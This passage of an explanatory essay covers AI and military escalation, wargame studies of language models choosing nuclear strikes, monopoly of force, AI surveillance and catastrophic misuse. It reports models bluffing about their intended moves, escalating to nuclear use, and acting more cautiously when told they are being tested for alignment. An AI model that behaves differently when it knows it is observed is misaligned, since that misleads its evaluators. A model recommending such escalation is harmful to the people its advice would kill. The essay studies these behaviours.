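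Such a channel could keep a misunderstanding from starting a war. If an AI agent from one country broke into the other's power grid without orders, a quick, credible explanation might stop the victim from treating it as an attack. As of 17 November, however, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

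Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two sides still had to decide which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough.

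None of this limits how far ahead either country may get. Bessent called the race and the military understanding "two very different" matters, and said America must stay ahead in the race. The dialogue's leaders, Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, are also economic officials, according to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report that gave 27 November as the date of the next session. The two presidents were expected to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami, according to the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

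## Escalation when machines advise or decide

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, for example from threats to gunfire or from conventional to nuclear weapons. AI could cause it if automatic systems react to one another before people can intervene, if a model recommends harsher steps than a leader would otherwise have taken, or if someone mistakes a false alarm or an accident for an attack. More time to decide would help people intervene and catch such mistakes, and officials can correct a misunderstanding through the new channel between Washington and Beijing only if they have time to use it. More time would do little for a leader who trusts bad advice.

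### Speed and the flash crash

The usual analogy for escalation at machine speed is the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. At its lowest point that afternoon, the Dow Jones index was down about 9 per cent on the day, and more than half of that loss had come within about five minutes. American regulators put much of the blame on an investment fund that had set a program to sell futures contracts worth $4.1 billion at a rate tied to trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought the contracts and resold them to one another within seconds, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. Prices steadied, and the market soon recovered most of its losses. Economists still dispute how much the fund was to blame.

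A "flash war" would work similarly. Each army's drones and missile defences would follow rules that looked sensible when engineers tested them alone, but the two armies' systems could trigger each other.

War differs from a market crash in several ways, most of which make war more dangerous. An exchange can halt all trading at once, but nobody has that authority over two armies. The exchanges also cancelled thousands of the most extreme trades afterwards, which is impossible with deaths. A falling price attracts buyers, so a crash tends to correct itself. Trading programs also interact every day, which gives their owners a chance to find faults, while two rival armies' systems might first interact in a crisis. On the other hand, money moves instantly, while a drone may need an hour to reach its target, and an army can run out of drones.

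Faster reactions can make each act provoke more acts if the delay had given people time to stop the next one. Speed alone does not have this effect, as the arithmetic of the reproduction number (R) showed. Suppose each border incident would provoke an average of 1.5 automatic responses if nobody intervened. If officers have time to stop half of these, R is 0.75 and one incident leads to an average of four in total, including the first. If faster systems leave them time to stop only a fifth, R is 1.2 and the exchange grows until something else ends it.

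Nobody has yet observed a flash war. An army could try to prevent one by building a pause into its own systems, such as a limit on how many shots they may fire before a person has to approve more. But a pause on one side gives the enemy an opening, so commanders would be most tempted to remove it when they needed it.

### False alarms and accidents

Misreading has a much longer record. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real attack would involve far more, and he reported a malfunction. He was right, because sunlight reflected off clouds had set off the false alarm. Four years earlier, American screens had shown a massive Soviet attack after data from a training exercise got into the live warning system.

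How far leaders should trust an alarm depends on how likely an attack is, as well as on how reliable the warning system is. Suppose a system never misses an attack but raises a false alarm once in 1,000 days. If the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, an alarm has about one chance in a thousand of being real. In a severe crisis, the chance of an attack might rise to one in a thousand, and an alarm would be about as likely to be real as false. AI that removed nine-tenths of the false alarms would give leaders good reason to trust the system more, but about one alarm in eleven during the crisis would still be false.

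The United States is modernising its nuclear command and warning systems, which already use partly automated technology to detect and track possible launches. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that AI could improve how these systems process, verify and present information. Adding AI to a warning system therefore does not necessarily make it more dangerous.

People can also misread a machine that is working correctly, or believe one that is wrong. In July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computer had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew believed it was descending towards them. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The battery's software had classified the plane as a missile, and its operators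 accepted the classification.

### How people treat a machine's advice

People may rely too much on a machine, which researchers call automation bias, or distrust it too soon, which they call algorithm aversion. According to Defense One (2026), researchers from Georgetown University, the University of Pennsylvania and the US Military Academy worry that using AI to shorten the time between spotting a target and firing may lead officers to delegate the decision to it.

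By contrast, Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) quotes a study of military decision-making that found strong algorithm aversion, especially when an attack would cause heavy collateral damage. When recommendations came with explanations, people were less averse to them and assessed them more thoughtfully. If officers are most sceptical when many civilians are at risk, their scepticism could keep them from following a model's recommendation to escalate, but it could also lead them to ignore a correct warning that the target is a school.

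Few experiments have put experienced decision-makers into a simulated crisis involving AI. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American research organisation, ran one in early 2023 with players who had at least ten years' experience in national security. The experiment, described in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, varied what the players knew about a rival's use of AI, so it examined their fear of the rival's AI more than their trust in their own.

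Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't cover advisory systems, such as those that analyse intelligence, recommend targets or rank a commander's options. In *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, Jacobs cites Tong Zhao of Princeton University, who says that major powers already use AI in wargames but that it is unclear how far they use it in actual military decisions. Zhao expects planners to rely on it more when they have very little time.

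### Payne's nuclear crises

The most detailed study of how language models handle a crisis is *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026). In it, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely modelled on the Cold War rivals. One state had more warheads and better technology, and the other had a much larger army. Each pair of models played six games and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

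On every turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's next move. It then announced an intended action and privately chose its actual one, so it could bluff. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from a ladder of 30 options. Eight were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. One returned all forces to their positions before the crisis, and the other 21 ranged from diplomatic protest to nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. The models received descriptions of the options but not their scores.

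Payne also added accidents. When a player chose a nuclear-level action, the software had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of raising it by one to three steps. Only the player whose action was raised knew it was an accident.

The table shows the share of each model's 14 games in which it reached each level. Nuclear signalling starts with an announcement that nuclear weapons are under consideration. Limited use means a tactical strike on a military target.

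| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or higher | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Limited nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic attack or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Strategic nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

In 95 per cent of all games, at least one side reached the level of limited nuclear use, and in 76 per cent at least one reached the level of strategic threats. The 95 per cent figure, which made most of the headlines, may include some games in which nobody used a nuclear weapon. The ladder places a threat to destroy cities above an actual tactical strike, so a player who only made the threat would still count as having reached the level of nuclear use.

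Strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two times GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme that an accident in the game escalated. In one of those two games, GPT-5.2 had shown restraint for 18 turns. Just before the deadline it chose several tactical strikes "strictly limited to military targets", which the software turned into an attack on population centres.

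Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games. Jacobs misreports this figure as the share of games in which models went further than their own reasoning supported. But models did often go further than they had announced. Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time at low levels of escalation, and went further 60 per cent of the time at the highest levels. An opponent who saw a sudden nuclear strike could not tell whether it was an accident or a deception.

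No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. The mildest action taken was to return to the starting positions, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of choices. Payne treats this as the status quo rather than as accommodation or withdrawal. Opponents seldom de-escalated after nuclear threats or strikes. They did so after 25 per cent of all nuclear-level actions and 18 per cent of those at the level of limited use.

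Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. In games without one, it reached limited nuclear use 17 per cent of the time and lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, it reached that level in every game and won six of eight. Payne warns that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the time limit may not explain the whole change.

### What the game rewarded

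The rules gave the models strong reasons to escalate. The side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to how much more extreme it was, with no penalty for civilian deaths, and a large enough gain won the game. Threats of strategic attack earned much less territory until one side had used nuclear weapons, which rewarded players for using them. The models did not see the scores, but they saw who gained after each turn.

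Several prompts also encouraged escalation. In the scenario where Gemini chose strategic nuclear war, the prompts for both players stated that whichever side struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation. Other prompts said that backing down would lead allies to defect. In every game about a rising power, models reasoned that they should act before the balance shifted. This looks like the preventive motive for war, but a prompt had stated that the rising power's opportunity might not come again.

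War on the Rocks' *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* describes a game that tested the effect of such instructions. AI players led two nuclear states in a border dispute and set their own aims. They avoided war, and did so again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the organisers told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. The organisers don't claim to know which difference from Payne's design mattered, because they ran each version only a few times and had players write their own moves instead of choosing from a menu. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) offers another, compatible explanation, that the models learned from a literature on nuclear strategy that covers coercion far more than restraint.

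Payne's findings fit earlier work. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five models in simulated conflicts and found that all escalated in ways that were hard to predict, in some cases to nuclear use. Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks LLMs Military Diplomatic Contexts* (2024) adds that the most escalatory model was the only one its developer had not trained on human feedback. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reused an earlier study's wargame design and substantially reduced escalation with a few interventions.

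### One model in three studies

Two other studies from 2026 also tested GPT-5.2, and the results differ enormously.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models for advice on 151 situations written by experts in international relations. In the half that concerned escalation, each model chose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. Each model answered every question five times, with the options in random order.

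*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models on a single decision in the last round of a board game. Each model advised the only nuclear power, which expected to win. A launch guaranteed victory, and retaliation was impossible. The prompt contained nothing about civilians.

| Study | Setting | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Touchent | Last move of a board game against a defenceless rival | 93–100% of runs |
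| Payne, with a deadline | Long crisis between two nuclear powers | 100% of games, including strategic threats |
| Payne, without a deadline | Long crisis between two nuclear powers | 17% of games, including strategic threats |
| Jensen and colleagues | Multiple-choice advice to a real country | Under 2% of answers |

Part of the gap arises because one study counts whole games and the other counts single answers. A game in Payne's study contained about 31 decisions on average, counting both sides. If each decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, a little under half of the games would include nuclear use. So a choice that is rare on any one occasion can become likely over a long crisis. But a little under half is still well short of 95 per cent, and the setting probably explains much of the remaining difference.

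Jensen and colleagues also found that models chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent of their answers on escalation, far more often than they chose nuclear use. All five runs of a model gave the same answer on only 43 per cent of these questions. On 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, so a leader who asked the same question twice might get opposite advice.

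Answers also depended on which country the model was advising. Models chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of cases when advising North Korea and in about 10 per cent when advising the United States. An earlier benchmark, CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*, found that all eight models recommended more escalation to the United States, Britain and France than to China and Russia. The two benchmarks used different models and questions, so neither establishes a general bias for or against a country. Some of the variation may reflect real differences in nuclear states' doctrines. Jensen and colleagues noticed that models sometimes cited China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

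Even the language of a prompt can affect how often a model escalates. In Touchent's study, when Claude Sonnet 4.6's side was already winning easily, the model launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and none in Japanese. In an evenly balanced game, it launched in 93 per cent of runs in English and 17 per cent in Japanese. The language made little difference when the side it advised was about to lose. To test the effect of the reasoning language separately, Touchent kept the easy-win prompt in English and told the model which language to reason in. It launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. Five of the nine models launched in nearly every condition, whatever the language.

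Touchent used a board game because several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. We can't tell from these studies whether a model that wins a game by choosing the nuclear option would recommend a real strike or refuse to, which seriously limits the conclusions we can draw about real crises.

### Tests that models can recognise

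A model may behave more cautiously because it has been told that it is being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including several released in 2026, to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they would be to start a war. The 32 scenarios varied the chance of success, public support, civilian and military casualties, and economic cost. Half of the trials included the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values."

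That sentence lowered the average score from about 21 to 7, and every model became less willing to fight. Without the sentence, the chance of success had the largest effect on 17 of the 20 models, but with it, civilian casualties had the largest effect on 12. On average, this happened mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support. The weight they gave to civilian deaths did not clearly increase. Chupilkin does not claim that the models were deceiving anyone, and adds that the low scores don't make them safe for military use.

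A model could therefore look safer than it is in ordinary use when an evaluation announces its purpose, and more dangerous when a game awards points for territory. Neither test puts the model in the position of an adviser whose recommendation might get people killed.

People may also escalate more freely in a game than in a real crisis, so human comparison groups would help show how much of this behaviour is peculiar to machines. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared players simulated by AI models with more than a hundred national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and small changes to the scenario affected their choices. But that game had no nuclear options, Payne's tournament had no human players, and Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with their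 models'. We therefore can't say whether a model would recommend nuclear use more often than a general given the same instructions.

### A higher level of violence or growth without limit

A model that favours harsher action does not necessarily make violence compound. Bad advice could double the deaths in every round of retaliation, but the violence would still die out if the reproduction number stayed below 1.

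Jensen and colleagues, Touchent and Chupilkin ask a model for one decision at a time. Their results show how readily a model would use force at a given moment, but they can't show whether two models would keep provoking each other.

Payne's games do contain feedback. In the scenario about alliances, the game between Claude and Gemini escalated to threats of strategic attack within 16 turns. The game between GPT-5.2 and Claude escalated to a nuclear strike on a military base in the enemy's homeland. When GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself, neither side went beyond the lowest level of nuclear signalling in 40 turns. The same dispute was stable or unstable depending on how strongly the two players reacted to each other, as in Richardson's model of arms races.

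This is the closest any of these experiments comes to showing compounding, but it doesn't give a growth rate. The scores on the ladder are Payne's labels, so a move from 450 to 900 does not mean twice as many deaths. Escalation is also limited, because the ladder has a top and each game ends when one side wins. The rules also rewarded the more extreme move, which explains some of the reaction.

A real nuclear war would also reach a limit, since each side can fire its warheads only once, but the first exchange could kill hundreds of millions of people. Payne's results suggest the danger is a sudden jump to catastrophic violence, whether or not the violence then grows exponentially.

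A better test of whether violence grows would start human teams and AI players from the same incident and count how many further attacks each attack provoked. It would need many repetitions, including some with no instruction to win. War on the Rocks calls for similar wargames, run as controlled experiments large enough to separate a real effect from chance.

### Human control of nuclear launch

Nuclear states have mostly responded to these dangers with declarations. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan) have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the principle together in November 2024. The understanding between Trump and Xi two years later is broader, covering military decisions that involve AI in general.

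A promise that a human will make the final decision doesn't cover the steps leading up to it. A president might have ten minutes or less to respond to a warning of incoming missiles. If AI had produced the warning, assessed the enemy's intentions and ranked the possible responses, the president would still decide, but with little chance to question any of it. A stricter commitment could require people to check the original sensor data, or forbid leaders to launch on a warning alone. Either would take time that a government might believe it did not have.

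Outsiders would also find it hard to tell whether a state had kept its promise, because a command system can look the same whether or not its software needs a person's approval. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter in the 1980s so that a small crew in a bunker could order retaliation if an attack killed the leadership. Most of the world learned of it only after the Cold War.

The strongest military argument for automation is that it may make threats more believable. A leader who threatens nuclear war might lose his nerve, and his enemy knows it. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective, and Payne cites their experiments suggesting that automated threats may gain credibility because they reduce human control. Less human control would also make a false alarm more dangerous, because nobody like Petrov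 could stop the response. A state that fears losing its arsenal in a first strike might be the most willing to accept that danger in return for more credible threats. North Korea and Israel, the two nuclear states missing from the list of seven, both have small arsenals.

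## Whether a monopoly of force ends violence

Concentrated power might stop violence from compounding, because escalation requires at least two sides that can hurt each other. An authority with a monopoly of force would have no rival to arm against or fear, and nobody could retaliate against it. The idea is much older than AI, and the history of states gives it some support.

### Hobbes and Weber

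Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651), soon after the English civil wars, that people need a common power to keep them from fighting. He gave three reasons why they fight without one: they compete for the same things, they fear one another, and they want to protect their reputations. Fear can lead even a farmer who wants only to keep his own land to attack a neighbour he suspects of planning an attack. Hobbes called life without a common power a state of war even when nobody was fighting, because everyone had to live as though an attack might come. His remedy was a sovereign strong enough to punish any attacker, so that nobody would need to strike first or avenge a murdered relative.

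Suppose each killing in a feuding society leads on average to 0.9 more (a reproduction number, R, of 0.9), so that one killing becomes ten in total, including the first. If courts and police prevent two-thirds of the revenge killings, R falls to 0.3 and the total falls to about 1.4.

In a 1919 lecture, Max Weber defined the state as a human community that successfully claims the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. A ruler whose machines could crush any resistance would have a monopoly of force without the legitimacy in Weber's definition if all his subjects regarded him as a usurper. Past states needed at least some people to accept their claim, so their record may be a poor guide to a ruler who needs no one's acceptance.

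John Locke thought absolute rule was a bad bargain. In 1689 he compared people who accept it to someone who guards against polecats and foxes but thinks it safe to be eaten by lions.

### Olson's bandits

*Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) explains why even a selfish ruler might protect his subjects. Warlords controlled much of China in the 1920s. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed people heavily but also used his army against bandits, and most people in his territory apparently preferred him to the bandits. Olson, an economist, calls a ruler like Feng a stationary bandit. A roving bandit takes everything he can carry, because anything he leaves will go to the next bandit, so people have little reason to produce anything. A stationary bandit collects more in the long run by taking only part of what people produce and keeping other thieves away. He also has a reason to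 forbid murder, since every subject pays him taxes.

How much the ruler does for his subjects depends on his share of any increase in national income. If he takes a third, spending another dollar on roads or police pays off for him only if it raises national income by at least three dollars. He therefore provides less than his subjects would like, and he sets taxes at whatever rate brings in the most revenue. Olson compares him to a rancher who waters and protects his cattle, rather than to a wolf that preys on elk.

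Whether a ruler seizes property or taxes it also depends on how long he expects to stay in power. Suppose a workshop is worth 100 and yields 10 a year in tax. A ruler who expects to last five years would collect only 50 in tax, so he gains more by seizing the workshop, while one who expects to last thirty years would collect 300 and gains more by taxing it. If AI made a ruler secure, it would strengthen this part of Olson's argument.

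*Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that Olson treats the ruler as something like a profit-maximiser, and cites Stalin and Mao as counterexamples. Olson partly anticipates this objection when he writes that the social costs of autocrats come mostly from their appetite for military power, prestige and larger domains.

### Violent death with and without states

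The best-known evidence for Hobbes's view comes from Steven Pinker, who estimated in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* that violence caused an average of about 15 per cent of deaths at prehistoric sites. His figure for the whole world in the twentieth century was about 3 per cent, including deaths from genocides and man-made famines. *A 2022 Update on Rates of Prestate Violence* (Pinker 2022) restates the claim that lethal violence was far more common before states.

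Later work suggests a smaller difference in violence between prehistoric and modern societies than Pinker estimated. *The prehistoric psychopath*, published in Works in Progress, draws on about 150 prehistoric hunter-gatherer sites, compared with 21 in Pinker's source. It finds that these societies were only somewhat more violent than the twentieth-century average. Pinker praised the study.

A few unusual cases can distort the averages. What We Owe the Future's *How violent was the pre agricultural world* (2023) attributes the high rate of violence at the end of the Palaeolithic almost entirely to one site, Jebel Sahaba, a cemetery in Sudan. It adds that skeletons understate violence, since many fatal wounds leave no mark on bone. Stats and Society's *Pinker is wrong and correct about human war and violence* reports that the anthropologist Brian Ferguson found that several of Pinker's cases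 were duplicates or single violent deaths, which don't show that there was a war.

Stateless societies also live in very different ways. Cold Takes' *Unraveling the evidence about violence among very early humans* finds that settled stateless societies look more violent than nomadic ones, and that both look more violent than the world today. If so, violence may have risen when people settled down and fallen later.

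The anthropologists Dean Falk and Charles Hildebolt make another criticism, arguing that per-capita rates ignore the effect of population size on war deaths. One killing a year in a band of 100 people is a rate of 1,000 per 100,000, which a country of 50 million would match only if it lost 500,000 people a year. The Scientific American article *Steven Pinker* reports their conclusion that non-state groups are on average no more or less violent than organised societies. This is a good reason not to call small societies bloodthirsty by nature, but the rate is still what people need if they want to know their own chance of dying violently.

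Our World in Data's *Data review* finds that rates of violence vary widely between societies but are significantly higher, on average, in those without states. This comparison cannot show that the monopoly of force caused the difference, because modern states also brought wealth, courts and schools. The highlands of New Guinea provide a more direct test. Australian patrols suppressed most tribal warfare there within a few years of taking control, and fighting returned to some areas in the 1970s as government control weakened.

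States therefore probably reduce feuding and raiding, though by less than Pinker's original numbers suggest. But all of these states had foreign rivals and depended on their own people, so none had the kind of monopoly that advanced AI might give.

### Killing by governments

The political scientist R. J. Rummel estimated how many people governments had killed outside battle, a category of killing he called democide. In *Death by Government* (1994), he put the total for 1900 to 1987 at about 169 million, more than four times his figure for battle deaths. He later raised his estimate for the century to about 262 million, mainly because he decided to hold Mao responsible for China's great famine and increased his figure for European colonies. Rummel concluded that governments kill more people the less anyone can check their power.

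Rummel's totals are probably much too high. He collected other people's published estimates and chose a number between the extremes, so a single wild guess could raise the result. He attributed about 43 million deaths to Stalin, while the historian Timothy Snyder, drawing on work in Soviet archives, estimates between six and nine million. Tomislav Dulić found similar problems in Rummel's figures for Yugoslavia. Researchers also disagree about whether to include famines like the one in China around 1960, when tens of millions of people starved, because a famine that officials cause through bad policy and then ignore differs from one they intend.

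Even if the true figure were half of Rummel's first total, governments would have killed about twice as many people outside battle as died in it. Pinker's 3 per cent already includes such killings, so this does not refute him, but it shows that a state can protect its subjects from one another and still kill them itself.

Cambodia is an extreme case. After the Khmer Rouge took the capital in April 1975, they faced little armed opposition inside the country for some time. By January 1979, about a quarter of all Cambodians had died. Demographers attribute perhaps half of these deaths to execution and the rest to hunger, disease and overwork, though 80,000 Hours describes them all as murders. The regime emptied the cities and abolished money, which no ruler trying to maximise his revenue would do. It needed people to grow rice and killed them anyway, so even a ruler who depends on his subjects'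 labour may not protect them.

The victims could rarely retaliate, so this violence did not compound through revenge. A monopoly of force can prevent feuds and arms races and still lead to catastrophe, because mass killing needs only an order and the means to carry it out.

### When people are no longer worth taxing

Olson's argument depends on subjects producing more for the ruler than they cost him. Suppose an average subject's work is worth 9,000 a year. The ruler takes a third, or 3,000, and spends 1,000 on police, roads and schools, so he loses 2,000 a year if the subject dies. Now suppose machines do most of the work so cheaply that the same person's work is worth only 900. The ruler collects 300 and still spends 1,000, so each living subject costs him 700 a year.

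Olson uses the same reasoning to explain why hunter-gatherers had little or no incentive to keep slaves. A captive could not produce enough beyond his own food to make guarding him worthwhile.

But a yearly cost of 700 per person is a weak reason to kill anyone. For 50 million subjects it comes to 35 billion a year, or 0.35 per cent of the income of a ruler whose machines earn him 10 trillion. A ruler who cared about his subjects even slightly could easily afford to keep them alive. 80,000 Hours suggests that most people could even be materially better off than today's richest, if the powerful allowed it. Rulers with oil revenue have differed in how much they share. Qatar provides its citizens with free schooling and health care, while most people in Equatorial Guinea have stayed poor as the ruling family grew rich.

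The more realistic danger is indifference. A ruler who didn't need his subjects' taxes would have less reason to hesitate before taking their farmland for solar panels or data centres, and might do so without considering how they would eat.

### A ruler whom no one can threaten

Autocrats repress people partly to stay in power. 80,000 Hours argues that a ruler who was certain to remain in power forever would no longer have a rational incentive to censor people or torture dissidents. The political scientist Barbara Harff's work on genocide and political mass murder gives this some support. She studied 126 internal wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997, and found that such killing started during 35 of them. Nearly all the cases she identified in that period occurred during or soon after such an upheaval. Governments that feel threatened therefore seem more likely to commit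 mass murder than stable ones.

But a secure ruler may still feel threatened. Stalin had defeated his main rivals by 1930, yet his police shot about 680,000 people in 1937 and 1938. Some historians think he feared that disloyal citizens would help an invader. A ruler with an army of machines might fear the engineers who maintain it, or the machines themselves. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because they rely on loyalty and sacrifice, which machines can only simulate, and because they have trouble punishing software that can move across borders. This argument applies to AI that acts independently, and is much weaker if the machines reliably obey.

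A ruler who did feel secure could still kill out of spite or ideology. No one could correct him if he was wrong, and he would face no consequences for abandoning his good intentions when they became inconvenient. In the past, a ruler's violence could end when he died or lost a war. The Vietnamese army ended the Khmer Rouge's rule, but a single global power would have no foreign enemy to do the same. The 80,000 Hours profile adds that a government run by AI might preserve a dictator's values after his death.

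Much therefore depends on who would seize such power. 80,000 Hours thinks it quite likely that people willing to seize it would have other bad traits. If so, even a small minority of cruel people could make up a large share of those who try. To illustrate with invented numbers, if 5 per cent of people with the opportunity were cruel, and they were ten times as likely as the others to try, about 34 per cent of those who tried would be cruel.

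The profile also describes a more hopeful possibility, in which someone reluctantly takes power to stop a race to build unsafe AI. But AI could also let a plotter known for his cruelty act without colleagues who might refuse to help him.

### Surveillance and unrest

We cannot yet study rulers whose power is secured by AI, but governments already use AI to watch their citizens. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examined police purchases of facial recognition in China during the 2010s. According to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*, the data included 9,267 episodes of unrest and nearly three million government contracts. Local police bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest.

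It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because police buy the technology where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared places with different stocks of police AI when the weather made unrest more likely. A stock one standard deviation larger reduced the weather's effect on unrest by a quarter, and a similar increase in the combined stock of AI and high-resolution cameras reduced it by about half. Cameras alone had no such effect, and neither did AI that other government departments had bought.

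Police forces also hired fewer people in the year after buying AI, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. This suggests surveillance was replacing some patrols. But the study measured unrest, not deaths or fear, and Beraja and colleagues say their findings do not mean China's stability rests mainly on AI.

Part of the effect may come from what people believe the cameras can do. *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (Olvera, 2024) quotes Martin Beraja as saying that autocracies "may end up looking less violent" because the technology discourages unrest before it starts. It also cites Steven Feldstein, who has interviewed security officials around the world and thinks agencies often exaggerate what their systems can do. Even cameras that can't recognise anyone can keep people at home if those people believe the exaggerated claims.

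More recent evidence from China is mixed. In *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence*, Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) note that recorded incidents of dissent have kept rising as surveillance has expanded. In 2022, protests against Covid lockdowns spread across the country despite heavy censorship. Surveillance makes organising riskier but does not resolve grievances such as withheld wages or seized land. Both findings could be true, since there might have been even more protests without the cameras. Carrozza and colleagues think AI helps governments that are becoming authoritarian more than those that already have extensive controls, because the newcomers can buy a system that China took decades to build.

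Eleven African countries have spent more than $2 billion on facial recognition and car tracking, including over $470 million in Nigeria, according to Semafor's *Africa’s rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026). The Inter Press Service says the real total is higher, partly because governments often keep such spending secret. Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026) argues that tyranny in Africa once required prisons, informants and secret police, but increasingly relies on software. The purchases show that governments want these tools, but don't show that the tools have replaced prisons.

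Language models could add to these systems. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) points out that state surveillance already uses abilities these models have, such as sorting text and mapping social networks. Russia's Oculus project, for example, detects banned material online and monitors the people who share it. ECNL (2026) describes how states also use spyware and online harassment to intimidate exiles without sending security forces after them.

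### Two regimes

As sensors and armed drones improve, deaths could fall while coercion becomes complete. For example, two countries might each have 10 million people and a single ruler. In the first, people strike, riot and ambush the police, and the ruler's forces kill 10,000 of them a year. In the second, sensors follow everyone and armed drones can reach any street within a minute. The ruler decides where people live, what work they do and what they may say. No one resists because it would be hopeless, so his forces have killed nobody for years.

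| Measure | First country | Second country | What the measure misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killings per year | 10,000 | 0 | Threats so effective that nobody tests them |
| Incidents of unrest | Many | None | Whether people are content or have given up |
| People who obey only out of fear | 4 million | 9 million | The people already killed |
| People the ruler could kill in a day | Thousands | Millions | Whether he would ever want to |

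The second country has far fewer deaths, and many people would choose to live there because they would expect to survive. Others would prefer the first, where resistance might still force the ruler to change a law or leave office. A death count cannot settle that choice, nor can it distinguish the second country from a well-run democracy, which may have no political killings either. The two differ in what would happen to someone who disobeyed or tried to vote the ruler out, but an outside observer has no such cases to count in the second country because nobody there tries.

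A record of zero deaths can also hide a serious risk. Suppose that each year there is a 1 per cent chance that the second ruler orders the death of a tenth of his people, out of anger or ideology. That is a million people, so expected deaths are 10,000 a year, the same as in the first country. Yet there is about a 60 per cent chance that fifty years pass without a killing.

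## What happens if the capability spreads

If advanced AI spread widely, no ruler could rely on a monopoly of force, but many more people might be able to kill thousands. Two well-known works argue that this would be very dangerous because existing governments could not stop everyone who wanted to kill on that scale.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons turned out to need materials that are very hard to produce, and Bostrom thinks this was lucky. If anyone could have made a bomb from household materials, hundreds of people might each have destroyed a city.

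The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, which today would be about 1.2 billion people. The argument has four premises:

1. Technological development continues and eventually produces such a capability.
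2. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing even the most widely condemned crimes.
3. The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security is at stake.
4. People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual".

The third premise matters most when a technology gives powerful states a reason to attack, for example by favouring whoever strikes first. The second and fourth matter more for attacks by individuals. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which threats of punishment would not deter. That share would be over 8,000 people worldwide.

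The danger depends on how easy an attack is and how much harm it does. If it took five people a year to make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. But if the same effort could release a deadly enough disease, a single successful group would kill billions.

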